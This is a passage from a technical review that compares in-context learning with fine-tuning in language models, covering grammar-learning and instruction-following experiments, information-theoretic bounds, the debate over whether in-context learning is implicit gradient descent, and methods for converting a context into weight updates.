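Trivia questions and banking messages resemble text that language models are trained on, and a public dataset may itself have been part of the pretraining text. Ghosh and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing languages. Each language is the set of strings that a grammar can produce by replacing symbols step by step, with a probability for each choice. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half, and higher-level rules arrange such pieces into longer strings of digits. One sample string takes 23 choices between two equally likely options, so its probability is about one in 8.4 million. Memorizing strings therefore helps little with recognizing new ones.

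The experiment used 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model was given between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, with no instructions, and was tested on 1,024 new strings. Fine-tuning made up to 50 passes over the example strings, while in-context learning repeated them in the prompt up to 16 times. The comparison used the number of passes or repetitions that worked best for each method.

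A model's loss also falls on slightly corrupted strings, so Ghosh and colleagues scored the models by how reliably their loss separated correct strings from corrupted ones. They made each corrupted string by taking a string from the language and making a single edit that broke the grammar. Suppose three correct strings have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and three corrupted ones have losses of 1.1, 1.6 and 1.8. The correct string has the lower loss in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC (area under the curve) of 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If another method lowered all six losses by 0.4, it would look much better by loss, but its AUC would still be 0.78.

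After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model had an AUC above 0.99. In-context learning was much less even across model families:

| Family | Fine-tuning, average for 1 to 1,024 strings | In-context learning, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
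| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The columns cover different numbers of strings, so the table can be used to compare model families but not the two methods. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings. In-context learning came close in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. The studies also used different kinds of fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues found in-context learning's clearest lead over LoRA, which Ghosh and colleagues did not test.

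In-context learning depended heavily on the tokens used to write the language. Ghosh and colleagues kept the same grammar but replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that barely occur in pretraining text. Fine-tuning did well on all three versions, while in-context learning did worst on the rare tokens. This could explain why the older Llama-2-7B did better in context than the newer Llama-3.1-8B, since their pretraining differed, but the study doesn't settle this. Bank messages with labels such as "lost or stolen card" use common words, so they would be close to the best case for in-context learning.

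Longer prompts did not close the gap. For models with long context windows, Ghosh and colleagues compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt, a practical lower limit. The two losses met by about 1,500 strings, or 77,000 tokens, and both began to rise near the end of the window. Repeating examples in the prompt also made in-context learning worse.

Repetition matters far more in fine-tuning. The median best number of passes was 7.5 for the Llama-2 models, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some of the studies in which in-context learning did better used only one to five passes of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in those studies probably fell well short of its best performance.

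Fine-tuning did better on the original language, but the two methods tied on languages with one to five altered grammar rules, and both did well only on the one closest to the original. On MNLI, a natural-language dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and new genres of text. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the genres are too similar to count as a real change of task, and that some models had already seen the data.

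Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the same strings are hard for both methods, by correlating the fine-tuned and prompted models' losses across strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. So the two methods behave fairly alike with a few examples, and less alike as each gets better at the language. This comparison uses raw losses, which they reject elsewhere, and they list this as a limitation. The problem is less serious here because a constant difference between the two sets of losses doesn't affect a correlation.

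All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to do better with both in-context learning and fine-tuning, so they expect fine-tuning to stay ahead. That is a guess, and fine-tuned models of every size in their tests already scored close to perfect, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

### Following instructions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared the two methods on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, unlike labels and grammar strings. They started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10.

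An earlier method, URIAL, put three example answers and a list of rules in the prompt to make base models behave like assistants. It worked only partly on MT-Bench, where Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with the URIAL prompt and Meta's tuned version averaged 8.00. But Meta tuned on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same examples, with set sizes from 3 to 4,000.

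With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn. In-context learning stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. The Decoder's *In-context learning proves competitive with LLM fine-tuning when data is scarce* reports that the methods stayed level up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and models given examples in the prompt did worse than the same models without examples.

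The second turn differs somewhat from the task in the examples, which were single exchanges. To test whether this mismatch caused the weak second-turn scores, Zhao and colleagues extended the three URIAL examples to two turns. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 5.17 without any examples. Mistral-7B's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as its score without examples. The form of the examples therefore explains much of the weakness in Llama-3.1-8B but little of it in Mistral-7B. Models fine-tuned on single exchanges did well on the second turn without two-turn examples.

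Much of the benefit of the examples in the prompt came from showing a style of answering. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions and left only the three answers, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score still rose from 6.25 to 6.83, over four-fifths of the gain to 6.95 with the questions included. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B. With six examples, the answers alone gave only about half the gain. Attaching each of the six answers to the wrong question, however, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13, from 7.81 with the right pairing.

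The 7.81 is probably too high, since Zhao and colleagues picked three of those six examples by how much they raised the MT-Bench score. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the score depends on how the model samples its words. With the URIAL method's sampling settings, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with the full prompt, so most of what looked like an effect of the examples came from the settings.

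### When everything fits in the prompt

If all the examples are in the prompt, the model has access to everything that fine-tuning could learn from them. It may seem odd, then, that fine-tuning can still win. The decomposition in the preprint by Chlon and Huang gives a precise answer. Let $Y$ be the answer to a new question and $Z$ whatever the model keeps from the examples, which is the stored keys and values for a prompt and the new weights for fine-tuning. Let $P$ stand for the true probabilities, $p_0$ for the original model's prediction and $p$ for its prediction after learning. Then for any single answer

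$$\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid Z)}{p_0(Y)}=\log_2\frac{P(Y\mid Z)}{P(Y)}+\log_2\frac{P(Y)}{p_0(Y)}-\log_2\frac{P(Y\mid Z)}{p(Y\mid Z)}$$

because the extra factors cancel. Averaged over many questions, the three terms on the right become the information stored, the prior repair and the decoding loss.

The prior repair is the same for both methods. A transformer's keys and values preserve everything in the prompt, so in-context learning stores all the information that the examples hold about the answer. Fine-tuning computes its weights from the same examples and cannot store more than that. Its decoding loss cannot be negative. Subtracting one gain from the other leaves

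$$\text{gain from fine-tuning}-\text{gain in context}\;\le\;\text{decoding loss in context}$$

So when the examples fit in the window, fine-tuning can win only by as much as the model fails to use what is in its prompt. Here is an invented case, in bits:

| | In the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prior repair | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Decoding loss | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gain | 3.5 | 4.0 |

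Fine-tuning gains 0.5 bits more than in-context learning, although it stores less. No form of fine-tuning could gain more than 5.0 bits here, which is the 3.5 bits gained in context plus the 1.5 bits that the prompted model wastes.

Models sometimes fail to use what is in their prompts, even in easy cases. Bertsch and colleagues tested models on questions that were already in the prompt with their labels. Given 250 examples, Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window gave the right label 97.9% of the time, while fine-tuning fitted its training examples perfectly in nearly all of their runs. The loss of accuracy could be much larger or smaller on new questions.

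Chlon and Huang checked the bound on a tiny transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, that they had trained only to fit linear relationships from examples in its context. They had designed the tasks, so they could calculate the information terms exactly. The model was already nearly optimal at using its prompt, with an estimated decoding loss of 0.27 to 0.43 bits. As long as the examples fit in its window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made it worse. Once the examples no longer fit, the prompt lost information and fine-tuning caught up. Fine-tuning did better from 128 examples on with a window of 8 examples, and from 256 on with a window of 16, sixteen times the window in both cases.

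GPT-2, the only pretrained language model in this comparison, is poor at using its context. On the Shakespeare passages, which are 64 tokens long, fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 0.16 bits per token after one passage and by 1.28 bits after 256. Beyond 14 passages the comparison is unfair, because GPT-2's context window holds only the most recent 14. A model trained extensively on long contexts may not show the same pattern.

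The bound also applies to probabilities, not accuracy, and a method can do better on one and worse on the other. Another of their tests compared TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from table rows in its context, with XGBoost, a decision-tree method trained on the same 128 rows. On a dataset of speech sounds, TabPFN needed fewer bits per label (0.61 against 0.81), but XGBoost predicted the right label slightly more often.

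Which method does better can also depend on the number of fine-tuning passes. In a test of recall rather than of new cases, GPT-2 had to continue a 512-token passage after a short cue. It needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token with the passage in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the passage, it needed 5.44 to 6.64 bits with one pass, 2.91 to 4.46 with four, and 0.23 to 0.36 with sixteen. Fine-tuning therefore did worse than the prompt after four passes but better after sixteen.

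## Is in-context learning a hidden form of gradient descent?

In-context learning and fine-tuning behave fairly alike when there are few examples. In 2022, several groups of researchers proposed that this might be because a transformer runs gradient descent inside its activations on the examples in its prompt. If ordinary language models did this, in-context learning would be a temporary kind of fine-tuning, and any difference in how the two generalize would need a separate explanation.

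*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) separates two versions of the claim. The strong version is that any language model pretrained on natural data actually runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, whatever the task. The weak version is that a transformer can do this for a given task with some choice of weights, which a researcher may have set by hand or found by training the model specially for that task.

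The claim is also ambiguous about what the gradient descent trains. It could be the transformer's own weights, or a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, such as a line fitted through a few points. The proofs are about these small models, while the best-known experiment on real language tasks is about the transformer's own weights. The evidence is good for the weak form of the claim but poor for the strong form.

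### A gradient step computed by attention

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest construction. It leaves out the softmax, which makes attention linear, and puts each input and its answer into a single token. The task is linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden weights $W$, the examples follow $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model must predict the answer for a new input $x$.

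Fitting $W$ by gradient descent starts from a guess $W_0$ and a squared-error loss:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_i (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

and so it changes the prediction for the new input by

$$\Delta W x=\sum_i \eta\,(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i^\top x)$$

Each term is the error on one example, multiplied by the inner product of that example's input with the new input. Attention without the softmax computes a sum of the same shape:

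$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

The two are equal if the key is the example's input ($k_i=x_i$), the query is the new input ($q=x$), and the value is the scaled error, $v_i=\eta(y_i-W_0x_i)$. An attention layer computes its keys, queries and values by multiplying tokens with fixed matrices, and each of these three is such a product. If $W_0=0$, the value is just $\eta y_i$. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, which only divides the learning rate by their number.)

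Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the loss at $w=0$ is $(0-2)\cdot 1+(0-4)\cdot 2=-10$, so one step moves the weight to $w=1.0$, and the prediction at $x=3$ is 3.0. Linear attention over the same two pairs gives

$$0.1\times(2\cdot 1\cdot 3+4\cdot 2\cdot 3)=0.1\times 30=3.0$$

without ever computing a weight.

The examples lie on the line $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6, and one step predicts 3, half of that. More layers can perform more steps. In this construction, each layer leaves the weight unchanged and subtracts the step's predictions from the stored answers. After the first step, the answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer then adds $0.1\times(1\cdot1\cdot3+2\cdot2\cdot3)=1.5$, raising the prediction to 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent moves $w$ from 1.0 to 1.5 and gives the same prediction.

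### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, usually with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions on 10,000 new problems nearly matched those of one gradient step with a well-tuned learning rate.

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so they also compared the weights. They corrected the trained weights for scale and averaged them with the hand-built ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as each original. When they drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together. The evidence is strong that this small network had learned gradient descent.

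Trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. Before each step, GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that a single learning rate works better across all directions.

The match weakened in more realistic settings. With softmax attention and layer normalization, a standard rescaling of activations, the trained models resembled the construction less closely. With inputs and answers in separate tokens, as in an ordinary prompt, a two-layer model took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer was used to copy each answer into the token of its input. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019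 for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. They suggest that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but they expect their results to explain only part of the process.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains why a single layer learns this algorithm. The paper assumes one linear attention layer, inputs and hidden weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and answers with random noise. Under these assumptions, it proves that the layer with the lowest possible training loss takes one gradient step from zero. It also cites a separate proof by Zhang and colleagues that training reaches this minimum.

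The best possible prediction in this setting is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. In one dimension it is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A single linear attention layer can multiply and add but cannot carry out this division (a matrix inverse in higher dimensions), and one gradient step is the closest it can get. Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule behind the answers with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks, under some symmetry assumptions. The best layer still took one gradient step on a linear model. In this setting, then, the limits of the layer seem to select gradient descent, which gives little reason to expect the same algorithm from a network with dozens of layers.

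Larger networks do use other algorithms, according to Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*. They too studied linear regression, and they proposed that a transformer encodes a small model in its activations and updates it with each example. Depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data, their trained transformers matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares. On the two examples above, these algorithms give clearly different answers:

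| Algorithm | Weight | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Ridge regression with noise variance 1 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| Least squares | 2.00 | 6.0 |

Akyürek and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the transformer contains the small model, because its later layers encoded the small model's weight vector. According to Shen and colleagues, gradient descent described only the smaller transformers in that study, and the larger ones behaved like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, found gradient descent with extra data transformations in their deeper models too.

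The algorithm also depends on the training data. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, dropped the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. With one linear attention layer and noiseless answers, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, meaning that each direction has its own learning rate. For a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, and with $n$ examples, the rate is

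$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

on the average loss. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With ten examples the rates are about 0.20 and 0.63, and with unlimited examples they rise to 0.25 and 1. So the trained layer takes smaller steps when it has less data.

In one dimension, with inputs of variance 1, the formula gives a rate of $1/(n+2)$ on the summed loss, or 1/4 for two examples and 1/12 for ten. A layer that has learned the best rate for one prompt length will therefore have the wrong rate for another. The rate can also be wrong for an unusual prompt. With a rate of 1/4, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) give a prediction of 7.5 instead of 6 for an input of 3, because inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than typical.

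The results are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best two-layer network performs gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate, but only after forcing most of the weights to zero and making the rest symmetric. For more layers, they proved only that preconditioned gradient descent is a critical point, where the training gradient is zero or nearly zero. Such a point is not necessarily the best solution, although the loss in their three-layer experiments was close to zero there.

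Recent overviews give the same account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that transformers can learn an optimizer, but that their training data shapes it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds that the construction becomes online gradient descent under a causal mask, which GPT-type language models use to prevent tokens from attending to later ones. This form of gradient descent processes the examples in sequence, and its step size never shrinks, so it isn't guaranteed to settle on the best answer.

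### The dual form and real language tasks

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the strong claim, that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves on their prompts. They start from an identity they call the dual form of attention. Training a layer with weights $W_0$ by gradient descent adds a sum of products, one for each training input $x_i'$ and its error signal $e_i$:

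$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x)$$

The last term looks like linear attention, with the errors as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues apply this in the other direction. They drop the softmax and split a prompt into the examples and the query text. Attention to the query text alone acts like a fixed matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ (for zero-shot learning), and attention to the example tokens $x_i'$ adds to it:

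$$\Bigl(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^\top\Bigr)q$$

$W_V$ and $W_K$ are the model's value and key matrices, and $q$ is the query vector. The sum acts as a temporary change to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, and Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx_i'$ meta-gradients.

This name assumes much of the conclusion. The values here are whatever the pretrained matrices produce, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' construction they are the errors of a specific loss. The algebra holds for any matrices, including random ones. *Learning without training* (2025) writes a context exactly as a weight change, but that does not make the change a gradient step. Dropping the softmax also matters, because with softmax, examples in the prompt take attention away from the query text, and the part that stands for $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ changes.

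The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, four of them about sentiment or subjectivity. They gave each model up to 32 examples, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. To make fine-tuning as similar to prompting as possible, they trained only the key and value matrices, in a single pass through the examples, one at a time and in the same order as in the prompt.

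They compared the two methods with four measures. The first is the share of questions corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected. The second is the cosine between the two methods' changes to the attention outputs, which is 1 when the changes have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The third compares the prompted model's raw attention scores on the query text with those of the model before and after fine-tuning. The fourth is a rank correlation between the attention that the training tokens receive under each method.

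| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections by fine-tuning that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Cosine of changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores to the fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

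Dai and colleagues take these numbers as strong evidence. The positive values show some relationship, but a cosine of 0.225 corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The first measure is high partly because the prompted model was often right. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a prompt correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected.

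The two methods also performed differently. Averaged over the six tasks, the larger model scored 54% without examples, 67% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning may have scored lower because it made only one pass over the examples, since Ghosh and colleagues later found that it usually needs many more.

Dai and colleagues also argued from an experiment with momentum, which often improves gradient descent by carrying over part of the earlier steps. They added an analogous term to attention, and in a model with 350 million parameters it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note earlier work had found helpful for language modeling. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent.

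### Similar scores without any training

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurements and included a model with random weights, which Dai and colleagues had not done. Such a model can't learn in context, so any similarity between its responses to a prompt and to fine-tuning must come from something other than in-context learning.

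They first corrected two of the measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Let $z$ be the original output, and let a prompt and a round of fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and after scaling and subtraction the two changes point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$. They share the term $-z$, so their cosine is

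$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14$$

Pure noise can thus score 0.25 on this measure, higher than either of Dai and colleagues' models. Without the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The second correction compared changes in attention scores instead of the scores themselves, which start out similar because they come from the same model.

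The averages below are over the five tasks for which Deutch and colleagues report the comparison:

| Model | Cosine of changes in attention outputs | Cosine of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for pretrained embeddings and layer norms | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fully random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The random models matched or beat the pretrained one on attention outputs. The attention scores are weaker evidence against the strong form, since the pretrained model has the highest average. That lead comes mainly from one sentiment task, where it scored 0.31 and the fully random model scored 0.05. Deutch and colleagues describe the untrained scores as comparable, which fits the attention outputs better than the attention scores. Still, most of the similarity that seemed to support the strong form also appears in models that learn nothing from a prompt.

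They also found a structural mismatch, which they call layer causality. In a prompted model, what happens at layer 10 depends only on layers 1 to 9. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 10 also depends on all the later layers, because the training program computes the error at the output and passes it backward. A forward pass has no backward path, so it can't directly reproduce the updates of ordinary fine-tuning.

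Deutch and colleagues trained each layer separately to see whether a different kind of gradient descent would match in-context learning better. They converted each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updated the layer to reduce that prediction's error. The average cosine over all six tasks rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. But the updates were also much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this caused the improvement. They also acknowledge that all these measures assume a gradient step in every layer and could therefore miss a model that takes such steps in only a few.

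### Different outputs from the same examples

Shen and colleagues compared the models' outputs, which avoids assumptions about individual layers. They gave LLaMa-7B, a 2023 Meta model, one to eight examples from each of four classification tasks, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning for 200 passes at several learning rates. Since gradient descent might act on only part of the network, they also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, in the middle of the network or near its end.

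Besides accuracy, they counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens were the same under both methods. As a baseline, they compared two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Two such prompts consistently shared more of these tokens than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. The gap appeared with all three kinds of fine-tuning and changed little across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

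So the two methods change the model's outputs differently in this test, but the test's design makes that result more likely. Training for two hundred passes on at most eight examples can easily cause overfitting. The fully fine-tuned model classified only 42% of news articles correctly with eight examples, compared with 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, and most pairs again had few tokens in common. If fine-tuning runs often differ from one another on this measure, a difference from in-context learning is weaker evidence that in-context learning isn't gradient descent. The experiment rules out a match only with these particular fine-tuning runs.

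Their second argument is that two equivalent algorithms must respond in the same way when the examples are reordered. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the errors of all examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's output. This argument doesn't depend on a similarity score, and it rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent.

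Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The order then matters slightly. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 6), which no line through the origin fits exactly, and the learning rate is again 0.1. One pass in this order gives $w=1.32$, and a pass in the opposite order gives $w=1.28$. Shen and colleagues tested versions that take the examples one at a time, and the prompted model was still much more sensitive to order. But they measured at intervals of 20 passes, and gradient descent became less sensitive to order as training went on, so their comparison is weak evidence about the single pass that Dai and colleagues used.

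Shen and colleagues also doubt that the hand-built weights resemble those of real models. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model as wide as LLaMa-7B, while the real matrices are far denser. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only the product of the key and query matrices has to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. A better objection is that the construction divides the learning rate by the number of examples without supplying that number to the model.

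Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis, not that they have refuted it. They tested a universal claim, about any pretrained model and any task, and concede that this claim may be too strong. They also could not search all the parts of LLaMa-7B in which a smaller model might be hidden.

### Which algorithm do large models approximate?

Work from 2025 and 2026 has shifted toward other algorithms that attention resembles. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the inner product $x_i^\top x$ with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. This brings the theory closer to real attention, whose softmax turns inner products into a different measure of similarity.

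In the worked example, with the same keys and queries and with 2 and 4 as the values, the scores at $x=3$ are 3 and 6. Softmax turns these into weights of about 5% and 95%, so the output is 3.9. Doubling $x$ to 6 raises the output only to 4.0, whereas the prediction from linear attention doubles from 3.0 to 6.0. Softmax attention averages the stored answers and gives most of the weight to the best match, so a single layer behaves more like a lookup than a fitted line.

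This also explains why the theories are hard to tell apart by experiment. After one gradient step from zero, a model's prediction is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. A nearest-neighbor search does nearly the same. Bertsch and colleagues found that long prompts help mainly by supplying similar examples, which fits both descriptions. The Bayesian account overlaps as well, since ridge regression is the Bayesian answer to the regression problem above and gradient steps can approximate it.

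In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied large language models using prompts that give each example a score, such as earlier attempts at a task and their grades. They compared the models' behavior to REINFORCE, a training rule that makes outputs more probable in proportion to their reward. They proved that attention with specific weights can similarly add up examples in proportion to their scores. In several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores, and the outputs moved toward the high-scoring examples.

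But the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and it concerns the direction the activations move. The experimental results could also have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned from ordinary text to imitate good examples would also attend to high scores, without any policy gradient.

The evidence supports the weak form of the claim, that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on a small model in its activations. Simple attention networks trained on regression do learn this, although deeper ones may learn something better. The strong form, that ordinary language models fine-tune themselves on their prompts, has lost most of its support, because random models reproduce much of the measured similarity and a forward pass cannot send errors backward. Pretrained models may still use something close to gradient descent in some layers or on some tasks, but a theory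 of gradient descent can't yet predict how learning from a prompt will generalize compared with fine-tuning on the same examples.

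## Can the effect of a context be written into the weights?

A context changes a model's activations and fine-tuning changes its weights, but a weight change can reproduce a change in activations. For any single query, a short formula gives a weight change with exactly the same effect as the context. This change is different for every query, while fine-tuning has to find one that works for all of them. Researchers have tried several ways to turn a prompt into one reusable weight change. On simple tasks, the result can do nearly as well as the prompt, as long as new queries have the same form as those used to produce it.

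### An exact update for a single query

In each transformer layer, attention passes its output to the feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $z$ be the attention output at the last token of a query that stands alone in the prompt. With examples in front of the query, that token also attends to them, and the output shifts to $z+\Delta$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues, in *Learning without training*, look for a matrix $U$ that, added to $W$, has the same effect without the examples:

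$$(W+U)z=W(z+\Delta)$$

The term $Wz$ cancels, which leaves $Uz=W\Delta$. One solution is $U=W\Delta z^\top/\lVert z\rVert^2$, because $z^\top z=\lVert z\rVert^2$. Substituting it gives the identity

$$W(z+\Delta)=\left(W+\frac{W\Delta z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\right)z$$

This $U$ has rank one, the lowest a LoRA addition can have. Other matrices also solve the equation, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. Adding it to $W$ doesn't change the output for any vector perpendicular to $z$.

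For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $z=(1,0)$ and $\Delta=(0,1)$. The right result is $z+\Delta=(1,1)$, and the updated matrix gives it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the context shifts a second query, $z'=(0,1)$, by the same $\Delta$. The right result is $(0,2)$, but the updated matrix gives $(0,1)$, the same as with no context, because $z'$ is perpendicular to $z$.

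A different $U$, with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, works for both queries. But no matrix works if the context also shifts a third query, $(1,1)$, by $\Delta$. Multiplying a matrix by $(1,1)$ gives the sum of its results for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so any $U$ that shifts the first two queries by $\Delta$ shifts the third by $2\Delta$.

An exact update is therefore very different from a reusable fine-tune. Fine-tuning computes one weight change from the examples before any query arrives. The exact update depends on $\Delta$, and computing $\Delta$ requires running the model on the query with the context in place, so the update saves no computation and has to be recomputed for the next query.

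The identity also explains little about learning. It holds for any context, even one without examples, and for recurrent networks, an older design that is worse at learning in context. Dherin and colleagues write the token-by-token updates as gradient steps, but note that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their evidence for the gradient-descent hypothesis comes from a small transformer trained on linear regression, where the updates from the context pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

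### Modern transformer blocks

A residual connection adds the attention output to the output of the feed-forward network, so the shift $\Delta$ also reaches the layer's output without passing through $W$. Dherin and colleagues reproduce this effect by adding $\Delta$ to a bias, a constant vector at the end of the feed-forward network, but models such as Llama and Gemma have no such bias.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, find other places for it. In Llama, a rank-one change to the network's last matrix does the job. In Gemma, they change a vector $m$ that rescales the network's output entry by entry. If $h$ is the output before rescaling, then each entry changes by

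$$\Delta m_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{h_i}$$

They prove that an exact update exists whenever the first weights of the feed-forward network can make up for any change in its input and the last weights can produce any change in its output. These conditions hold for Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Falcon and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. The conditions would fail for a network that scales its output to a fixed length with no trainable rescaling afterwards, but they know of no real model built that way.

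To convert a whole model, they run it once with the context and record each layer's output. Then they run it without the context and update the layers in order, so that each one reproduces its recorded output. They tested this on Gemma 3, using a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot as the context. In 32-bit arithmetic, the updated model picked the same tokens without the request as the original did with it. In a 16-bit format, the two models agreed on only 87.5% of tokens, because $h_i$ can be tiny. If $\Delta_i$ is 0.5 and $h_i$ is 0.001, the scale has to change by 500. A more stable version of the update raised agreement to 100%.

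Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute every update for every token, each time incorporating the request and all the text so far into the weights. They present the result as a description of what a context does. They don't claim that it is an efficient way to store a context or that a transformer actually computes such updates.

### One update for many queries

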